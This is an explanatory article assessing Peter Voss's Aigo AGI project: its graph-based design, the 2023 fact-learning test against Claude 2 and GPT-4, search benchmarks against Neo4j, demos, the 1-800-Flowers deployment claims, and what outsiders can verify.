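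The team doesn't always rely on incremental learning. An interviewer asked Voss whether bad information at an early "age" could do lasting damage, as it might to a child. Voss answered that the team can change the lesson and retrain the system from scratch, which takes between a few minutes and an hour or two, according to the FindTube transcript. Retraining makes sense when the engineers have changed the learning algorithms. But using it to correct a bad lesson sidesteps the ability to unlearn, which Voss and Jovanović list among the essential requirements of AGI. It is also practical only while the curriculum is small, and could not be repeated for every mistake found in a system with years of experience in an accountant's office.

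### How the system might learn what Tina wants

One test in the 2023 paper included these sentences: "Tina wants a dog and a cat. Actually, Tina only wants a cat." Voss and Jovanović give no algorithm for handling them, so the following steps are reconstructed from their general description.

First the system parses the sentence, identifying who wants something (Tina) and what she wants (the dog and the cat). AGI Innovations' *AIGO*, an undated slide deck about an earlier version, puts the total effort at 100 person-years and attributes most of the development to the parser. Its example is "I shot an elephant in my pajamas", where the parser has to work out who was wearing the pajamas.

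Next the system looks for the concepts in its graph. For this test it began with a few thousand general ones, such as "person" and "animal". If "dog" and "cat" are among them and Tina is new, the system creates a node for her, probably links it to "person", and adds two "wants" links. These can't point to a particular animal such as Rover, because Tina doesn't want a specific dog, so the system also needs a way to represent a dog that may not exist.

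The correction is harder. "Actually" signals that something earlier needs to change, but the second sentence doesn't mention the dog. The system has to find what Tina wanted, keep the cat and work out what else to withdraw. If Tina had said last week that she wanted a bicycle, a human listener would understand that she still does, because "only" refers to the pets under discussion. Short-term memory could help the system make this distinction, because the dog's node would still be active and the bicycle's would have faded.

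Finally, someone asks a question. The answer depends on what the system did with the old link.

| Question | If the system deleted the link | If it marked the link as withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| What does Tina want? | A cat | A cat |
| Does Tina want a dog? | Unknown, unless a missing link counts as "no" | No |
| Did anyone say she wanted one? | Unknown | Yes |

Marking the link is better, and it fits Voss's remark on the Data Engineering Podcast that the system can tag each piece of information with its source and date. Such tags would also let a person trace an answer back to the sentence it came from, an advantage over a language model.

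Aigo's other advantage would be that its graph still contains the corrected fact after the conversation ends. But the graph can store only what the parser has turned into nodes and links. A critic raised this problem in the blog post *INSA versus English* (2025), asking how Aigo would handle figurative phrases such as "a bridge too far", or what people leave unsaid because it is too obvious.

### What existed in 2023

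The system that took this test was much simpler than the design. Early prototypes had sight, sound and touch in a simulated world, but the commercial versions concentrated on speech and text. Voss and Jovanović write that by 2023 the system no longer had multimodal input or output, or "low-level, integrated vector support". It had a fast graph, a parser, inference and the ability to learn new facts in conversation. It still relied on rule systems and hard-coded functions, which they planned to rebuild as structures in the graph so the system could change them by learning.

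The 2023 system therefore could not have learned about Rover in the way the paper describes. It had no camera, and no lower-level vectors from which to build up a dog. Its basic concepts came from an ontology, a ready-made hierarchy of concepts. Voss had criticised this approach in 2002, in a part of his essay that he wrote with Shane Legg. They discussed Cyc, a long-running project to enter millions of common-sense facts into a database, and asked whether facts about cats and dogs could mean anything to a system that had never seen an animal. The same question applies to an Aigo that learned about Tina's pets from text alone.

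The 2023 system had only a symbolic component, so it was not neuro-symbolic in the usual sense, which Belle and Marcus use in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*. It was closer to DARPA's first wave because it no longer used vectors and its rules were written by hand. Unlike a conventional expert system, though, it could learn facts during use.

### INSA and the current system

Voss's Substack post about the Integrated Neuro-Symbolic Architecture (INSA), as quoted in *INSA versus English*, promises the "powerful non-brittle pattern matching ability of neural networks". The critic found this hard to reconcile with incremental learning, since Voss holds that language models, which are neural networks, can't learn incrementally. The objection would be strong if INSA used a conventional network, but Voss seems to mean something broader by "neuro". In the FindTube interview, he said that Aigo had never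 done deep learning. He described System 1 as fuzzy pattern matching and System 2 as logic and language, with both using the same graph. In that broader sense the design is neuro-symbolic, and it descends more from Fritzke's growing network than from the transformer.

The current system is also closer to the design than the 2023 one was. According to Voss, in late 2024 the team took its latest commercial engine, removed the handwritten rules and specialised code, and restored vision and other perceptual input. He writes that the system has reached roughly the language and reasoning ability of a three- or four-year-old, with less than ten person-years of effort and no cloud computing costs, and that the team is now working towards the level of a five-year-old. He has not published a technical description of the rebuilt engine comparable to the 2023 paper.

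*Towards Incremental Learning in Large Language Models* (Jovanovic and Voss, 2024; last revised September 2025), which Voss cited against language models in his interview, reviews other people's work. It covers four families of methods, including continual learning and mixtures of specialised sub-networks, and finds that none updates the core model incrementally in real time. Austin Next, a podcast that interviewed Voss, lists the review beside the INSA post, but it doesn't explain how Aigo does any better.

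### The roadmap

The 2023 paper divides the remaining work into stages named after levels of education.

| Stage | Work planned in 2023 |
|---|---|
| "High School" | Put vector learning back into the graph; add concept formation; train question-answering and advanced language; add the learning of actions; begin partly independent study, checked against several sources |
| "Graduate" | Become a language-based assistant, then one that can operate a PC; improve vision and mouse control; model space and time; extend metacognition; add far more common knowledge |
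| Full AGI | Improve autonomous learning, high-level reasoning, capacity and speed |

The second item is surprising. In a paper called *Concepts is All You Need*, concept formation was something the authors still had to add.

Voss's newer roadmap is organized by human age, from three to adulthood, after which the system teaches itself science and mathematics to graduate level. His target is an AGI that runs on one ordinary computer and can learn any job that an educated remote worker can, with no more material, help or time than the worker would need. He has a team of 12 and says he needs about 50 more people to finish within 18 to 24 months. He sees no fundamental theoretical or technical obstacles and considers the project past the research stage and in "full development mode".

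That confidence rests on an assumption Voss has held since 2002, that abstract thought, language and logic are elaborations of the pattern processing found in animals and need no further basic mechanisms. He acknowledged then that this was controversial. If he is right, going from the level of a four-year-old to that of an adult will mostly take more lessons and engineering. Otherwise, the project will stall at some age level for reasons that extra staff can't fix, and success at the four-year-old level wouldn't reveal this in advance.

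### What Voss has not published

Outsiders can't fully evaluate the algorithms from the published descriptions. Voss wrote in his 2002 essay that he had left out some details because they were proprietary, and the 2023 paper is less specific about learning than that essay.

The first is the learning rule for language. Nudging is a reasonable way to learn a dog's height, but the 2002 essay doesn't explain how a system would learn how "actually" affects the sentence before it. The essay dealt mainly with animal-level abilities and put language outside the project's scope at the time.

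How concepts form is also unclear. Clustering similar vectors will produce groups, but almost any collection of things is similar in some respect. The system needs a way to tell which groups are worth keeping, such as dogs, and which are not, such as brown things that weigh 20 kilograms.

Voss says that the system detects when a new sentence conflicts with what it has stored, and that its tags can include the reliability of each source. Those tags would help when a textbook disagrees with a stranger, but not when two good textbooks disagree or when both sentences come from the same source, as with Tina. The system would need a way to choose between replacing the old fact, keeping both and asking someone.

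The last gap is scale. Reasoning may become a problem as the graph grows, though storage probably won't. If each node has ten links, a search three links deep covers up to a thousand paths, and one six links deep covers up to a million. Letting activation fade keeps the search small but may miss a relevant fact a few links too far away. A graph with a few thousand concepts is a weak test of this trade-off, which would come up constantly in a graph that held an adult's knowledge.

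## What the published tests, demos and customer claims show

Voss and Jovanović's test at the end of August 2023 also used a graph with a few thousand concepts. They compared how well Aigo and two language models learned new facts, and Aigo won by a wide margin. This is still the main published result in Aigo's favour, but the company ran the test itself and described it in three short paragraphs.

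### Learning 419 facts

The two language models were Claude 2 and the version of GPT-4 in ChatGPT, both in their standard form. The testers gave each system 419 simple English statements, some of them related, like the pair about Tina's pets. Then they asked 737 questions. They counted an answer as correct if it was on topic, grammatical and based on the correct source of information.

| System | Context window | Score |
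|---|---|---|
| Aigo | None; facts go into the graph | 88.89% |
| Claude 2 | 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) | 35.33% |
| GPT-4 | 8,000 tokens | Under 1% |

The published scores of 88.89% and 35.33% don't quite fit a test of 737 questions. With that total, 655 correct answers would be 88.87% and 656 would be 89.01%, while 260 would be 35.28% and 261 would be 35.41%. Half marks wouldn't produce the published scores either, though a small miscount would, since 656 out of 738 is 88.89% and 260 out of 736 is 35.33%. The discrepancy is far too small to change the ranking, but the scoring must have involved something that Voss and Jovanović left out.

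GPT-4's score probably reflects how the test was set up more than the model itself. On thoughtbot's podcast *Aigo.ai with Peter Voss* (2023), Voss attributed the score to GPT-4's 8,000-token window, saying the model "basically just couldn't remember any of this stuff". The two sentences about Tina are about eight tokens each. At ten tokens each, all 419 statements would take up about 4,200 tokens, roughly half the window. The questions would add another 7,400, before counting any replies. The statements alone would therefore probably have fitted, but the whole conversation would not. If the testers typed in the statements one at a time, ChatGPT's replies could have pushed many of them out of the window before the first question.

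Even that doesn't fully explain a score below 1%, which means at most seven correct answers, because the latest statements should still have been in the window when the questions began. Voss and Jovanović write that GPT-4 was "unable to perform the test", so it may have failed near the start, in which case the figure isn't really a score. The testers could have kept the statements in the window by sending them again with each question. Voss might object that the model would then not be remembering anything, but this would have shown whether GPT-4 understood the sentences. In the test as run, a wrong answer could mean either that GPT-4 misunderstood a statement or that it no longer had it.

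Claude 2's result is better evidence for Voss. Even if each message and its reply took 50 tokens, the whole test would take about 58,000, well within Claude's window, so Claude probably had all the facts available. It still got nearly two-thirds of the answers wrong, which fits Voss's complaint that models can't reliably use the text in their windows. But without seeing the answers, nobody can tell whether some were marked wrong because Claude declined to answer, or because it answered from general knowledge and so failed the condition about sources.

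Aigo's roughly 82 wrong answers would be just as informative. By default, Aigo keeps everything it is told, so the errors probably came from parsing or inference, the parts of the system outsiders know least about, rather than from forgetting. A list of the missed questions would show which kinds of sentence the parser mishandled and how often the system failed to combine two facts.

A more serious problem is that Aigo's team marked the answers and apparently wrote the questions too. People who know which sentences their parser can handle will tend to write those kinds of sentences, even if they are trying to be fair. Voss and Jovanović warn of this danger in the same paper and recommend that an outside party design the benchmarks, so that the tests cover what a system should be able to do and not just what it can do. They also mention a document in preparation, "Benchmarks for Proto-AGI",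 and give a link for the details of the fact test. Web searches turned up neither the document nor the details.

They also turned up no rerun against newer models. A rerun would be cheap, and the original comparison soon became outdated because OpenAI released a version of GPT-4 with a 128,000-token context window that November. Aigo's score would still be useful evidence if a neutral examiner could reproduce it, because learning a fact from one sentence is part of Voss's first requirement for AGI. The test did not cover learning a new skill or forming a new concept.

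### A million searches

Voss and Jovanović also timed how long Aigo's graph and Neo4j, a widely used graph database, took to find a node. The last column here is calculated from their figures.

| Searches | Aigo | Neo4j | Neo4j, per search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 0 ms | 6 ms | 6 ms |
| 100 | About 0 ms | 83 ms | 0.83 ms |
| 1,000 | 1 ms | 838 ms | 0.84 ms |
| 100,000 | 49 ms | 73,809 ms | 0.74 ms |
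| 1,000,000 | 446 ms | 747,017 ms | 0.75 ms |

Over a million searches, Aigo took about 0.45 microseconds per search and Neo4j about 747 microseconds, so Aigo was roughly 1,670 times faster.

In the longer runs, Neo4j's time per search hardly changes, which suggests that each call has a fixed delay. Neo4j usually runs as a separate program. To find a node, another program has to send it a request, wait while Neo4j interprets the request and runs the search, and receive the answer. The search itself may take only a small part of that time. Aigo searches inside its own memory, where an ordinary lookup table also takes less than a microsecond. If the testers made a million separate calls to Neo4j, they mostly measured the time spent communicating with it, and could have reduced that time by putting many searches into one request. Voss and Jovanović don't give the size of the graph or describe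 the set-up, and ask readers to contact them for details.

The result supports their decision to build the graph into the program. If understanding a sentence took 10,000 lookups, Aigo would spend about 4.5 milliseconds on them, while a program that called Neo4j this way would need 7.5 seconds. But Voss made a much broader claim in the FindTube interview, saying his graph was a thousand times faster than any commercially available graph database. The published test covers only one rival and one operation. It doesn't measure how fast either system follows links or adds new facts, both of which Aigo has to do constantly.

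It also involves no reasoning. Working out which nodes matter to a question is much harder than looking up a known node. Extra speed is of limited help with this because the number of paths grows so quickly with depth. At ten links per node, a program that is 1,670 times faster can search only about three steps deeper in the same time.

### Demos and an unplanned request

Voss and Jovanović cite a video of an "elder companion" as evidence when they write that Aigo's conversational versions demonstrate learning, memory, reasoning and question answering. They also link to a web chat demo. AGI Innovations' slides link to an older video, labelled a "2016 internal milestone demo", and Voss mentions "several impressive demos" of a prototype from around 2019.

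The system's progress is hard to judge from this material. The slides list deep parsing, short- and long-term memory, learning from a single example, and deductive and inductive reasoning. Voss and Jovanović describe the 2023 system in much the same terms. The system may have become far better at each of these things, but neither a list of features nor videos of different tasks can show that.

A demo shows that a system did something at least once, in a situation its makers chose. That proves the task is possible, but it is poor evidence of general intelligence, which requires handling situations nobody prepared for. Voss told thoughtbot that his prototypes could read Wikipedia, integrate the material with what they already knew, discuss it and ask for clarification when unsure. No recording of this has turned up. One would be more persuasive than a shopping chat, especially if an outsider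 chose the article.

At least one outsider has tried Aigo with a request of his own. In early 2023, Newsday reporter Ken Schachter used the Aigo chatbot on the website of 1-800-Flowers, an American gift retailer and Aigo's best-known customer. He first asked for a get-well bouquet and a fruit basket for delivery to Cleveland, for about $140. The chatbot asked for the recipient's name and then the location. Schachter typed a hospital's full address, but the chatbot asked for the location again and moved on only after he clicked a hospital icon. It then asked what he was shopping for, and he had to choose "Get well" from a menu.

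After choosing a bouquet, Schachter typed that he wanted a fruit basket too. The chatbot replied that this was "not a valid selection". The next two products he picked were unavailable. The chatbot offered him a human agent, and he gave up.

This was only one conversation, and the missing stock may not have been Aigo's fault. Still, Schachter's experience fits the complaint Voss made to thoughtbot later that year, that ordinary chatbots force customers down a flowchart and don't use context. The retailer may have wanted a fixed sequence, since Voss said in the same interview that business customers need a predictable system and don't want it to learn by itself. If so, the shop's chatbot is weak evidence about what the underlying technology can do, whether it performs badly or well.

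### The 3,000 agents

Voss's best-known commercial claim is that Aigo replaced 3,000 call-centre agents at 1-800-Flowers. The page for Metacast's *Can AI Ever Be Truly Intelligent?* (2024) quotes him: "we replaced 3000 agents". On Intel's podcast he said Aigo had saved the retailer "1000s of call center operators". The Atlas Society's biography, *Peter Voss*, uses a similar figure as a "proof point" for the technology.

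Voss gave a fuller account in the 2026 interview, saying that the retailer normally hired 3,000 people for two weeks around Valentine's Day. He said Aigo took over the chat support and automated 90% of it, so the company didn't have to hire as many. Three thousand people working for two weeks do about as much as 115 people working for a year. That is the most labor Aigo could have saved, because Voss did not say that the company avoided hiring all 3,000, and some of them presumably answered telephones.

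The 90% figure is also narrower than it appears. In 2023, Voss said 89% of customers could serve themselves, but only "on the things that we've implemented". A chatbot that handles few kinds of request can still score highly on that measure. His estimate for prospective customers was more modest. He said Aigo might save them half the staff in a call centre of 100 people or more, depending on the business.

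1-800-Flowers has confirmed part of this. Audible's listing for *Delighting Customers through Hyper-Personalized Gifting Concierge using Chatbot with a Brain* describes a podcast episode in which the retailer's chief technology officer, Abi Sachdeva, explains why the company adopted Aigo in 2022. The listing contains no staffing figures. The number 3,000 appears there as the number of companies from which the retailer chose Aigo. Newsday reported that the retailer hires temporary staff for Valentine's Day, but not how many or whether Aigo had reduced the number. No statement from the company supporting Voss's figure has turned up.

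The retailer has since switched to agents from Decagon, which builds them on large language models, according to Decagon's *How 1-800-Flowers.com® delivers customer care during life’s most meaningful moments*. The two companies first ran a 45-day trial with real customers during the peak season at Harry & David, one of the retailer's brands. Decagon competed with one other finalist on customer satisfaction and the share of conversations that didn't need a human. Satisfaction reached nearly 93%, at least ten points above the earlier automation.

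The page is Decagon's own marketing, doesn't name Aigo, and describes the earlier systems as "homegrown", so it doesn't show that Decagon beat Aigo. Aigo had also put its commercial business on hold in late 2024, which might be reason enough for a customer to look elsewhere. But the trial was a live comparison on measures that the customer chose in advance, and Aigo's own record lacks evidence of that kind.

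Other commercial evidence is thinner. Infosys, a large Indian IT services company, formed an alliance with Aigo in 2022 and became a global reseller of its licences. On its web page, Infosys promises special support for each of the first ten customers, but it names no customers and gives no results. Voss told thoughtbot about other uses, including a student assistant and a diabetes coach, but didn't name a customer for them either. He writes that the commercial technology has earned more than $100 million in revenue. He doesn't break the figure down, so it may include sales by his earlier company, SmartAction.

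Revenue on that scale would show that businesses found the product useful, and the work at 1-800-Flowers was substantial. Voss said it involved about two dozen connections to the retailer's systems, such as those for stock, orders and deliveries. Frank Schneider of Verint, which sells competing software, told Newsday that a call handled by a person cost about $10 to $15, compared with 50 cents to $2.50 for one handled by a machine. At those prices, a system can pay for itself by handling only routine requests, which doesn't require general intelligence.

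Aigo's deployment could have tested memory between conversations, an ability that matters to Voss's larger argument. He said the system would remember whom each of the retailer's 20 million customers bought gifts for, and on what occasions. An ordinary order database can record much of that. Remembering a passing remark would be more impressive, for example if a customer mentioned that her niece was allergic to lilies and the chatbot steered her away from them a year later. Neither company has published evidence on how well Aigo did this, and Schachter's single conversation couldn't test it.

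The cost of setting up the system is better evidence about general intelligence. Voss said that preparing Aigo for 1-800-Flowers took several hundred thousand dollars' worth of work because people had to enter business rules and concepts by hand. By his own call-centre test, an AGI would have read the manuals and started work. He acknowledges this, writing that the company stepped into the Narrow AI trap "with eyes wide open" to get a product to market. The set-up cost could also be used to measure progress. If the new system could learn the same job from the retailer's manuals, that would be a large advance on the old one, and a customer could confirm it.

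### What outsiders can check

Voss has published a good deal about his ideas, including six papers and essays listed in the notes to his Austin Next interview. Much less is available to anyone who wants to test the system.

| | Public | Not found |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The 2002 essay, the two 2023 papers, the roadmap and other essays | Source code (neither the September 2023 paper nor the roadmap links to any) |
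| Tests | Total scores for the fact test; Neo4j timings | The questions, the answers, "Benchmarks for Proto-AGI" and any rerun |
| Demos | Videos of the web chat, the elder companion and the 2016 milestone | A demo from 2025 or 2026; a version that outsiders can try |
| Commercial use | Interviews with Voss; pages from a customer's podcast and a reseller | Staffing or performance figures from a customer |
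| Outside evaluation | Schachter's conversation | A systematic test by anyone outside the company |

Voss and Jovanović thank Pat Langley, a leading researcher on cognitive architectures, for his comments on their August 2023 paper, but this doesn't show that he examined the system.

The lack of published scores matters most for the current engine, which Voss puts at the level of a three- or four-year-old. He writes that the team checks each milestone with its own benchmarks and with "industry-standard cognitive tests", but he doesn't name the tests or give any scores. The team's regression tests are no substitute, because they only compare one version of the engine with the next. The same staff write both the lessons and the tests, so the engine could do well by learning only what the tests cover. An outside psychologist could guard against this by giving it a standard test for young children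 that the team had not used in training.

Voss doesn't plan to release the system publicly until the team has fully validated its learning and reasoning, and he intends to offer it first to exclusive partners in various industries. He said in 2023 that an Aigo agent could run on a five-year-old laptop, so computing costs should not prevent an earlier trial.
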